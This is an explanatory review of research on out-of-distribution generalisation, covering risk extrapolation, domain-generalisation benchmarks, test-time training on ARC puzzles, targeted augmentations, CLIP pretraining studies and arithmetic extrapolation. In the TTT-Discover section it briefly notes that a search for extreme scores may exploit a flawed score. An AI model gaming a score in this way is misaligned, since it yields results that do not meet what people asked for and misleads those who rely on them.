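Suppose a learner has to choose between the colour rule and the shape rule. ERM selects the colour rule because that rule's average training error is 15%, against 25% for the shape rule. Group DRO also selects the colour rule, because its worst training error is 20%, against 25% for the shape rule. Risk extrapolation combines the errors with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. With a weight of 2 on domain 1 and −1 on domain 2, the colour rule's weighted error is 2 × 20 − 10 = 30% and the shape rule's is still 25%, so the learner chooses the shape rule. Weights of 8 and −7 would give the colour rule a weighted error of 90%, the same as its error in the test domain.

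Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version more effective. It minimises

R₁ + … + R_m + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m),

where R₁ to R_m are the average losses in the m training domains and β determines how much their variance matters. With a large β, training may even make the model worse in an easy domain so that it does equally well in all of them.

This version got 68.7% of the test digits right, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for group DRO. Krueger and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on the same task, though, and they note that some of the results in the comparison depended on tuning with test data. They also tried the method on DomainBed, a set of benchmarks, choosing the settings with data from the training domains only. There it averaged 52.1% on Colored MNIST, compared with 52.0% for ERM, and the two were about level on three other image datasets. This may be because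 the colour rule scores higher than the shape rule on any data from the training domains, so a developer who tunes on those data has no reason to choose a large β.

Risk extrapolation also fails when some domains are harder than others. Suppose one hospital has a blurry scanner, so no model can get below 20% error there, while 5% is possible at another hospital. Equalising the errors then means raising the second hospital's error to 20%. Krueger and colleagues found that the method did poorly on artificial tasks with this kind of unequal noise.

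Equalising errors across domains has some theoretical support when the domains are different enough. Krueger and colleagues prove that in a linear system, a predictor with equal errors across domains must have found the true causal rule if the domains include three different interventions on each input variable. With 10 input variables, that means 30 interventions. They assume that the learner observes all the causes of the answer and that the noise is equal. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, this result is a reason to collect data from places where something has changed.

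### A model of how domains differ

Developers sometimes know more about a shift than its direction. If two hospitals stain tissue samples differently, the same cells will look pinker in one hospital's images than in the other's, but the difference in colour doesn't affect whether they are cancerous. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, turn this kind of knowledge into two assumptions: a single transformation, with a setting for each domain, accounts for all the differences between domains, and this transformation leaves the right answer unchanged.

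Since nobody can write down a formula for stain colours, Robey and colleagues learn the transformation from the training domains. An image-translation network separates what an image shows from how it looks, so it can redraw the same cells in another style. They train the classifier on the labelled images and penalise it whenever redrawing an image changes the prediction. The penalty's weight increases if the predictions change by more than a small margin and decreases otherwise.

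On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, Robey and colleagues' method was 94.8% accurate, compared with 73.3% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). On aerial photographs of land use, it was 52.3% accurate, compared with 51.3% for ERM. Robey and colleagues attribute the large gain on tissue images to their network's ability to vary colour and brightness. Such changes may matter much less in the aerial photographs, though Robey and colleagues don't test this.

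Colored MNIST breaks the method's assumptions, because the colour of a digit depends on its label, but the method still got 63.5% right in the domain with reversed colours. ERM got 10.0% there and risk extrapolation 10.1%, with settings chosen by holding out a training domain. The translation network learned to turn a red 5 into a green 5, so the penalty taught the classifier to ignore colour. Just adding the translated images to the training data gave only 22.5%.

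The same penalty would do harm in a task where colour matters. Suppose a classifier has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and one farm's photographs contain mostly red tomatoes and another's mostly green. The translation network might learn to recolour the tomatoes, and the classifier would then have to give the same answer for the red and green versions of each tomato. Somebody has to know which differences are irrelevant, because the images alone don't show this.

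### Turning a new value into a new combination

Each of these methods prepares one predictor for a range of possible domains. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) instead relate each test point to a training point, a method they call bilinear transduction.

Suppose a learner knows that y is 1, 2, 4 and 8 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has to predict y at x = 5. It has never seen an x as large as 5, but 5 = 3 + 2 is just a new combination of parts it has seen, since 3 is a training point and 2 is the difference between training points such as 0 and 2.

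The learner trains on pairs of training points. One point in each pair is the anchor, and the learner predicts y at the other point from the anchor and the difference between the two. These pairs fill in parts of a table in which each entry is the value of y at the point reached by adding a difference to an anchor.

| | Anchor 0 | Anchor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Difference 2 | 4 | ? |

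Filling the gap requires an assumption about how anchors and differences combine. The simplest is that each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Moving from difference 0 to difference 2 multiplies y by 4 at anchor 0, so under this assumption it does the same at anchor 3, giving 4 × 8 = 32, which is correct if y keeps doubling.

If the true rule were y = x² + 1, the three known entries would be 1, 10 and 5. The learner would predict 50, but the right answer is 26.

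The actual method is more flexible. One neural network turns the difference into a list of p numbers and another does the same for the anchor. The prediction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Two numbers are enough for a sine curve, because

sin(x′ + Δ) = sin(x′)·cos(Δ) + cos(x′)·sin(Δ),

where x′ is the anchor and Δ the difference. The training range from −π to π has a width of 2π, so anchors and differences from this range can reach any x up to 3π. The learner could in principle extrapolate the sine without anybody supplying sine and cosine features. A polynomial of degree 9 would need lists of ten numbers, and in experiments the method worked well on several repeating functions but much less well on polynomials.

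Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the method extrapolates under three conditions. First, the training pairs must cover enough of the table so that only a block of combinations is left to fill in. Second, the true function must have the form the method assumes, with lists of length p. Third, the known part must contain p rows and p columns that aren't combinations of one another, because otherwise several ways of filling the block would fit the known entries.

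If the average squared error on training pairs is small enough, the error on test points is at most that error multiplied by

κ² · (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

Here κ is larger when the training pairs cover the table more thinly, M is a limit on the size of the true answers, and σ² is smaller when the known rows or columns are nearly redundant. With κ at its minimum of 3, M = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the factor is about 9,200. The bound is therefore weak unless the model fits the training pairs almost perfectly.

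Bilinear transduction did better in practice than this suggests. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push an object to places on one side of a table and then had to push it to the other side. With bilinear transduction, the object ended up 0.02 from the target on average, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary neural network and 0.012 for the expert whose demonstrations the robot learned from. A network that received the same pairs but didn't have to combine them by multiplication had an error of 0.159. In an easier task, where the robot only had to reach a place, a simple linear model did as well as bilinear transduction.

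The method stops working once a test point is more than one width of the training range away. In the doubling example, the largest difference between training points is 3, so the method could reach x = 6 but not x = 7. It also needs inputs whose differences are meaningful. Subtracting one position on a table from another gives a useful result, but subtracting one contract from another, word by word, gives very little. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that a suitable representation exists, and finding one may take most of the effort in other domains.

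### Training on the test problem

Test-time training uses the problem itself as training data. Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The procedure hides the answer of each pair in turn and has the model predict it from the other two pairs, which gives three small training puzzles. It adds rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, and briefly trains a small set of extra weights on all of them. The model then answers several transformed versions of the real test grid, and the procedure reverses the transformations on those answers and selects the most common ones. It starts again from the original model for the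 next puzzle.

With test-time training, a language model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the puzzles in ARC's public validation set. In some experiments, the model was up to six times as accurate as it was without test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on similar puzzles before test-time training.

The procedure assumes that each example pair's answer can be worked out from the other pairs. If only one of the three pairs shows what happens to blue squares, nobody could work out its answer from the other two, and training on it rewards guessing. This kind of test-time training also needs examples with known answers, and many questions people ask a language model don't come with any.

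In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why test-time training works that applies even when the test case falls within the model's training distribution. They think large models are still too small to represent everything in their training data well. Any particular case involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned, so brief training on related data can devote more of the model's capacity to them.

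A straight line approximates the curve y = x² more accurately at a known target point if it is fitted only to the part of the curve near that point. The line that best fits the curve from x = 0 to x = 10 is off by about 8.3 at x = 5, while a line fitted only from x = 4.5 to x = 5.5 is off there by about 0.08. The second line is no more complex than the first and uses no new kind of data.

Hübotter and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this situation, specialising can greatly reduce error. They also find that related photographs can be described with a small number of shared concepts, as their explanation requires. If they are right, a gain from test-time training isn't by itself evidence of OOD generalisation. The gain should also shrink if models become large enough to represent all the relevant concepts well at once.

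*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, the most specialised method here, which is meant to find one good solution to one open problem. A language model proposes a solution, a program scores it, and reinforcement learning updates the model's weights before the next attempt, which often starts from one of the model's better earlier attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score. By that measure, a model whose attempts all score 70 is better than one that usually scores 20 and occasionally 95. The second model is better for someone who needs a single solution, so TTT-Discover gives priority to the most promising attempts, even if this makes the model worse at everything else.

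One test problem, from Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound on a constant in this problem from about 0.38092 to 0.38088. It also produced faster programs for graphics processors and improved on earlier results in algorithm design and biology. These results all used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, and cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

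The method depends on a score that can improve gradually. If a program can only mark a proof right or wrong, and the first thousand attempts are all wrong, the scores don't show which attempt was closest. A score that doesn't quite measure what people want is also dangerous, because the method searches for extreme scores and may find a solution that exploits the difference.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

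A solver can also use a puzzle's examples without updating its weights. It can write a program that turns each example input into its output and then run it on the test input, which is called induction. Or it can follow Vapnik's advice and predict the test output directly, which is called transduction.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two models with the same architecture on the same ARC puzzles, one to write Python programs (induction) and the other to predict output grids directly (transduction). The models solved rather different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better when the rule was perceptual and hard to put into code.

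A program has the advantage that the solver can test it on the examples and discard it if it fails. Li and colleagues therefore used a program when they found one that fitted every example, and the direct prediction otherwise. This combination solved about 57% of the public validation puzzles. It can still fail when a program fits every example but isn't the intended rule, so the problem of choosing a hypothesis remains.

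Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning*, point out that such a combination only chooses between two finished answers. If a problem takes four steps and each model fails at a different one, both answers will be wrong. They give examples of such disagreement within list-processing tasks. In one, the correct step was to divide every number by 3. The program-writing model divided by 4, while the other model predicted the resulting list correctly. In another, the correct step was to calculate running products, and only the program-writing model did so.

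TIIPS alternates between two models. One writes the next operation of a program, and the other, the guide, can predict what the data should look like after that operation. TIIPS first tries to write the whole program without the guide. If this fails, it starts again with guidance for the first step only, then for the first two steps, and so on. After the guided steps, the program-writing model works directly towards the final output, so it may recover from a bad prediction by the guide.

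Zenkner and colleagues report that TIIPS did better than earlier systems in three domains, including text editing and list manipulation. It learned from correct programs in small programming languages designed for these domains. TIIPS has to end with a program in one of these languages, so it can't solve a task that needs an operation the language can't express, however its two models take turns.

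### What the general model contributes

Most of these methods specialise a model that has already been trained broadly. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks, and the systems of Akyürek, Li and Yuksekgonul started from language models. Bilinear transduction and TIIPS are exceptions, but they need people to supply more structure, such as a useful way to subtract inputs or a small programming language.

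This supports the case for general methods. Three pairs of grids are far too little data to train a large network from scratch, so most of the ability must come from earlier training. The test-time procedure is also the same for every puzzle. The approach is close to Sutton's view that systems should keep learning from experience. But the rotations and colour changes are targeted heuristics that suit grids of coloured squares and would make no sense for contracts.

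People who favour targeted heuristics can reply that the general model did much worse without specialisation. If Hübotter and colleagues are right, this will remain true for any model too small to represent everything well. A developer with a narrow purpose would then have a reason to specialise even a very good general model.

A known target can make the problem much easier, as the hopeful LessWrong commenter said, but it helps most when it comes with something to learn from, such as solved examples or a score. The sceptic's worry about hacks applies best to methods that require a developer to foresee the shift, by naming the groups or deciding which differences are irrelevant. It applies much less when a system gets this information from the problem itself, as a player of *Baba Is You* does by trying things and seeing what happens. A system that trains on its own attempts could do the same.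 That is practical in a game, where a failed attempt does almost no harm, but not when each attempt is a treatment for a patient.

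## Evidence from image recognition

Group DRO and risk extrapolation did well on tasks that suited them, but a developer facing a new domain often doesn't know which method will suit it. In image recognition, researchers have tried three approaches to much the same problem. Some designed algorithms meant to help with any unseen domain. Others designed augmentations (altered copies of the training data) for one specific shift. Others trained models on a very large and varied collection of images before adapting them to the task.

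### Algorithms for any unseen domain

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that each contain several domains. One dataset, PACS, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A test on PACS might involve training a model on the photographs, art and cartoons, then measuring its accuracy on the sketches.

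"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with 13 algorithms designed for unseen domains. CORAL trains a network to produce features with the same averages and correlations in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains it to produce features for which the same simple classifier is best in every training domain. These methods are general because nobody designed them for specific domains such as cartoons or hospitals, though each assumes something about what stays the same between domains.

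Earlier papers had used different networks and different ways of choosing the settings, so it was hard to tell whether an improvement came from the algorithm or the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same budget of 20 random settings for each hidden domain. Every algorithm also started from the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, except on two datasets of handwritten digits. They repeated the study three times, which meant training 58,000 models. ERM averaged 66.6% across the seven datasets, and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.5%. Nine of the 13 did worse than ERM, including group DRO with 64.8% and risk extrapolation with 65.6%.

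Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat well-tuned ERM by more than one point. This is true of the averages above, where they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. When they chose settings by hiding each training domain in turn, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points, but both scored lower than before. They found none of the improvements over ERM statistically significant. Switching from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 made more difference than any of the algorithms, raising ERM's average from 62.8% to 66.6%.

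The algorithms may help a developer more if they have some data from the target region. On Colored MNIST, IRM and risk extrapolation scored about the same as ERM when the settings were chosen with data from the training domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 67.7%, risk extrapolation 67.0% and ERM 57.8%. They don't consider this a valid way to compare methods for unseen domains, because it uses data from the domain being tested.

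Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether all of the tests are sensible. There is no obvious reason why a network trained only on realistic images should recognise cartoons, and someone who needs to classify cartoons could collect and label a few. The 2020 version of their paper rules out rotating the training images in a dataset whose domains differ only by rotation, because this would use too much knowledge about the shift. DomainBed therefore tests algorithms without such knowledge, so its results don't show that the knowledge is useless.

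### What later comparisons found

More recent algorithms may have a small real advantage. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.1% for IRM, compared with 85.5% for the newer algorithm Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM, also newer. The margins of error for ERM and SAGM are about one point each, so SAGM's small lead over ERM is probably not just luck.

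*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports larger average gains for a new method, between 2.1 and 4.2 points on three of DomainBed's datasets. In these tests the pretrained network stayed frozen, so training couldn't improve its features. ERM averaged 62.2% on PACS under this restriction, compared with 85.5% in DomainBed, where training could adjust a larger network. In one test that fine-tuned the whole network, with photographs as the hidden domain, the new method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. The paper's explanation is that the pretrained network could already classify photographs almost perfectly, so a better algorithm could add little.

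Benchmarks have also moved towards shifts that occur in practice. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most of the earlier reported gains came from inconsistent testing. WILDS, a later collection of ten real-world datasets, showed that accuracy still drops sharply even for methods that do very well on artificial tasks.

### Randomising only what misleads

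Ecologists identify wild animals using camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph whatever passes. They want a classifier to work on pictures from cameras that weren't in its training data. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) first asked which features of a picture differ between cameras.

The animal looks much the same at every camera, but the background differs. Some background details, such as the number of trees, are spurious features because they have nothing to do with the species. The type of habitat, such as dry savanna or rainforest, remains a useful clue at new cameras because an African elephant, for example, is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. A classifier may need that clue when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

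Flipping or cropping the pictures leaves the misleading trees in place, while training a classifier to ignore the whole background discards information about the habitat. So Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto a random background from a training camera that had also photographed that species. An elephant might be pasted among the trees from another savanna camera, but not into a Guatemalan forest. The classifier is then trained on elephants among many different arrangements of trees, so no single arrangement helps to identify them.

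### Why more photographs from the same cameras don't help

Gao and colleagues analyse this in a linear model, in which the learner predicts a number

y = a · (animal features) + b · (the camera's habitat) + noise.

Here a and b are fixed weights. Each picture gives the learner the animal features, a noisy reading of the camera's habitat features, and noisy readings of its spurious features. The learner can have unlimited pictures from each camera, but only D training cameras.

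With few cameras, some spurious features will match the habitat by chance. If two savanna cameras each have two trees in view and the only forest camera has three, counting trees identifies the habitat in every picture. A million more pictures from the same three cameras would not change this.

Let C be the extra error, beyond that of the best possible linear predictor, of a learner that ignores the background completely. Let p be the number of background features, including both habitat and spurious ones. When D is smaller than p, the expected extra error of ordinary training is at least

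C · (1 − D/p).

Generic augmentations such as flips don't lower this limit, since they only make up for a shortage of pictures. When the spurious features are randomised, the model has to learn only the habitat features. Once there are enough cameras to learn those features, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, where D is the number of cameras.

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 habitat features and 500 spurious ones, and made the variance between cameras 10 times the variance within a camera. For 200 training cameras, their formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of C with ordinary training and at most about 6% of C with the targeted augmentation.

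The model assumes that new cameras come from the same pool as the training cameras. It does not cover a continent where similar savannas contain different animals, so that the habitat itself could be a misleading cue.

### The gains, and what they required

Gao and colleagues tested the approach on three real datasets. iWildCam contains camera-trap images, with 243 cameras in the training data. The task in Camelyon17 is to decide whether tissue from hospitals outside the training data contains a tumour. The augmentation randomly varies the colours of the two tissue dyes, because these differ between hospitals. The task in BirdCalls is to identify a bird in a recording from a new microphone, and the augmentation pastes each call onto another recording from the same region. Although BirdCalls is an audio dataset, the network receives each recording as an image of its frequencies over time.

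Macro F1 rose from 33.3% for the best alternative method to 36.5% on iWildCam, and from 31.8% to 37.8% on BirdCalls. F1 combines how often a classifier is right when it names a species with the share of that species' pictures it finds. Macro F1 averages this score over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 90.5%. The alternatives included generic augmentations as well as CORAL and IRM. On iWildCam, most of the algorithms that try to make features the same across domains did worse than ordinary training, which fits DomainBed's results.

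A less selective version of the augmentation also helped, but not as much.

| Training data | iWildCam, macro F1 | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Background from a suitable habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

More than half of the gain over ordinary training therefore came from varying the backgrounds at all, and the rest came from knowing which features to preserve.

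The designers needed a lot of information for this. For the camera traps, they had to know that habitat predicts species, and they needed the outline of each animal. For the recordings, they needed to know when each call occurs, at what frequencies, and which region each microphone was in. For the tissue, they needed to know that dye colour doesn't matter.

Such an augmentation should help on another dataset if the same spurious feature varies there. The tissue-colour augmentation came from earlier work in pathology and has helped on other tissue images too. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), which compares 28 algorithms, found that adding it to ordinary training considerably improved performance. It would not help with camera-trap pictures, which contain no dyes. The idea of pasting an animal into a suitable habitat did carry over from photographs to bird calls, but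 only after someone had worked out what counts as a habitat in a recording. The principle behind a targeted heuristic can be much more general than the heuristic itself, as long as people work out how to apply it to each new kind of data.

### Training on the web

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP classifies a new picture by choosing which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best, so it doesn't need labelled examples for the task.

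CLIP attracted attention because it did well on images that earlier networks handled poorly. Most of those networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that CLIP's accuracy was 63% on ImageNet's own test photographs and 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the same categories. A network trained only on ImageNet that scored 68% on the photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches.

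Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on two of their datasets, which allows a comparison of all three approaches.

| Approach | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best generic method | 33.3% | 75.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5% | 90.5% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 43.5% | 96.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with targeted augmentation | 45.5% | 97.1% |

Broad pretraining helped more here than the targeted augmentation, even though CLIP was not designed for camera-trap or tumour images. The augmentation added only 1 or 2 points. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of pretraining, because it doesn't separate the effect of CLIP's training data from that of using a large model.

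A recent result from pathology supports the same conclusion. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) compares general models for text and images with models pretrained specifically on tissue. The models had to pick which of two images shows the same class of tissue as a reference image, when the correct one comes from a different slide or hospital. The general models did better. However, some of the tissue images come from well-known public collections, so they may have been in the general models' training data.

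### Whether CLIP had seen the answers

The same doubt applies to CLIP's performance on sketches, because the web contains many sketches. Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its training data, while the captions, the training objective and the number of images contributed little. But they didn't establish which property of the data was responsible. A varied collection might teach a model features that work on any kind of image, or it might just contain images like those in the tests.

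In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much of CLIP's performance depends on training images that closely resemble the test images. They combined about 200 million web images with ImageNet. For each test sketch, they then removed every image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, which eliminated 8.3 million images in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest still recognised 44.8% of the sketches, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on the full set. The researchers concluded that such resemblance explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

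That procedure removes sketches of dogs that look like those in the test, but it leaves plenty of sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural photographs from what they call renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. When they applied these classifiers to a training set from the 2023 study, they found around 11 million renditions, perhaps more, still in it.

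They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural photographs. It recognised 39.7% of test photographs but only 17.8% of renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, and accuracy on photographs hardly changed. CLIP therefore seems to recognise drawings largely because it trained on drawings, though not on drawings of exactly the same things.

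On most rendition tests, a model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample of the web. This ratio was about the same for 4 million images as for 57 million, so using more photographs didn't close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold for much larger collections but haven't tested that.

Training on photographs still helped models recognise drawings. A model that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

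### Styles that resemble each other

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether training on other unusual styles could prepare a CLIP model for sketches if it had never seen any. The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and Quickdraw, a collection of simple doodles. The team trained models on datasets of similar size and tested each on the same sketches.

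| Training images | Sketches recognised |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches only of things that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The rise from 19.5% to 30.1% is probably the best evidence here that variety helps a model in domains it hasn't seen. But the model without sketches still scored well below the 44.3% it could have reached with sketches of the right objects.

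Adding sketches of some objects to the training data made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a heuristic. If all the training sketches show cats, for example, a model may learn that anything sketched is a cat and so call a sketched dog a cat. Their next experiment supported this explanation, as adding sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%. Partial knowledge of the target region can therefore hurt if it creates a new spurious feature.

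The benefit of variety also depends on which styles are added. Some helped a lot, while others made little difference or did slight harm. When Kempf and colleagues tested the models on Quickdraw doodles, they failed to generalise even with all the other styles in the training data. The researchers found that the models shared few internal features between doodles and the other styles, so what they had learned about paintings or clip art helped little. This resembles the experiments with tropical cyclones, where only training on other strong storms helped.

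### What fine-tuning adds after broad pretraining

Many recent algorithms for unseen domains start from CLIP, so a higher score on DomainBed might be due to the algorithm or to CLIP. To separate these, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP's image features, before any fine-tuning, matched its text features for the correct label of each test image. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy could be close to zero on images with a poor match and was nearly perfect on those with a good one. The match predicted success much better than the presence of a similar-looking image in the pretraining data did.

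Every method tested did badly on the images that CLIP hadn't learned to match, and a recent method did slightly worse on them than a combination of older ones. Some of these images may be hard for any model, so lower scores on them are to be expected. But if newer algorithms were getting better at extending what models learn in pretraining, they should have improved at least somewhat on these images.

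On this evidence, a larger and more varied training set mostly widens the training distribution, and models trained on it extrapolate only fairly short distances beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether similar results hold for language models. Widening may be all that a developer needs, because the web already covers many of the kinds of image people care about, without anyone having to foresee each one. Broad pretraining therefore covers far more than an augmentation for tissue dyes does. It helps much less with a new kind of scanner, or any other source of images that hardly appears on the web. In those cases the developer has to know how the new images differ from the old ones, or collect and label some new ones.

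## Evidence from arithmetic and new combinations of known parts

The distance between test and training data is easier to measure in arithmetic than in images. Nobody can say exactly how far a given sketch is from the 400 million images that CLIP trained on, but researchers can train a model to add numbers of up to 20 digits, test it on numbers of 21, 50 or 100 digits, and check every answer. They have used such tasks, along with small artificial languages, to find out what lets a model apply a rule beyond its training data.

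### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line once it is far enough from its data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how quickly this happens for an idealised, infinitely wide network. Along any direction away from the origin, the gap between the network's slope and its final slope shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as the inputs left the training range.

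If a network is trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, it continues beyond x = 3 roughly along the line 6x − 9, because the curve has a slope of 6 at that point. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, which may be tolerable, but at x = 200 it gives about 1,200 instead of 40,000. Rocha and colleagues measured a similar output at x = 200, about 1,100, in a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

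The same property lets ReLU networks extrapolate very well when the true rule is linear beyond the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised network learns a linear rule everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. Suppose a café's profit falls by a fixed amount for each penny that coffee or milk goes up. If both prices only rose in the training data, the network's fit could bend at zero price change and give wrong predictions when a price falls. Ordinary linear regression couldn't make that mistake because it can only fit linear rules.

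The training data also need to include every bend in the true rule. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network can learn the absolute value of x from an interval around zero and then extrapolate it with essentially no error. It could also represent a zigzag with 50 teeth, but it won't continue the zigzag correctly if it was trained on only three of them.

### Building the algorithm into the network

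A network can extrapolate a nonlinear rule if its architecture contains the rule's nonlinear operations. Xu and colleagues show this for finding the shortest route between two places on a map.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves this problem by updating a distance for every town:

new distance to u = min over neighbours v of (old distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

Suppose we start in town A. Roads lead from A to B (length 4), from A to C (1), from C to B (2) and from B to D (5). After one round, the best distances are 4 for B and 1 for C. In the second round, B's distance falls to 3, because the route through C is shorter, and D gets 4 + 5 = 9. In the third round, D's distance falls to 8.

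A graph neural network has a similar structure. It stores numbers for each town and repeatedly updates them by applying a small network to each neighbour and combining the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn to add a distance and a road length. Addition is linear, so the small network can also add the lengths of roads longer than any in training.

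Most graph networks add up the results instead. The small network then has to produce numbers whose sum equals the smallest route length. This requires a nonlinear rule, which the network can approximate within the training range but not far outside it. When Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of network on larger maps, new map layouts and new road lengths, the networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better. The difference was smaller on maps like those in training, so a developer with no larger maps to test on might not notice which design was right.

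The number of roads in the training maps also mattered, with larger errors when there were very few or very many. With few roads there is often only one route, so the network may never have to compare two.

Developers can also build the nonlinear parts of a task into the inputs. In another experiment, a network had to predict how objects move under each other's gravity, and it failed for masses and distances outside the training range. Xu and colleagues then gave it, for each pair of objects, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of their distance. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but the remaining calculation was linear and the network extrapolated better. However, the researchers had supplied most of Newton's law of gravitation themselves. They acknowledge that finding the right structure often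 takes domain knowledge or a long search through possible models.

### Marking the place of each digit

Each step of addition involves only two digits and a carry, but a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, first has to find the right two digits. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was harder for transformers than the addition itself.

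A transformer usually gets information about order from positional embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mark where each symbol is. One common kind gives each symbol's position counted from the start of the text. If we write 4321 + 4321 with the units first, as 1234+1234, the first number occupies positions 1 to 4 and the second 6 to 9, so the units digits are at positions 1 and 6. If the first number had seven digits, they would be at 1 and 9.

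Abacus embeddings restart the position count at each number. The units digits in both numbers and in the answer share one marker, the tens digits share the next, and so on. The model can then match digits by their markers, much as a child lines them up in columns.

If the count always started at 1, a model trained on 20-digit numbers would never learn the marker for the 60th digit. So during training the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100, which is the same for every number in a batch. A 20-digit number might get markers 57 to 76. This way the model trains on markers up to about 120 without seeing a number that long. It still can't go beyond the largest marker it trained on, so the developer has to choose the maximum length in advance.

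McLeish and colleagues trained small models for a day on one graphics processor, using sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. They tested the models on longer numbers, up to 100 digits, and counted an answer as wrong if any digit was wrong. Standard transformers with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% right. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also fed the problem into every layer again and ran the same block of layers more than once. The models could handle numbers six times as long as those in training, compared with a previous record of two and a half times.

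Abacus embeddings also worked for subtraction, with no change in the training settings. For multiplication, they helped models reach near-perfect accuracy on numbers of up to 15 digits, but the training data already included numbers of that length. Results for sorting were mixed. The models trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and Abacus embeddings were compared with FIRE, a positional method that wasn't designed for numbers.

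| Sorting test | FIRE | Abacus | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both longer numbers and longer lists | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

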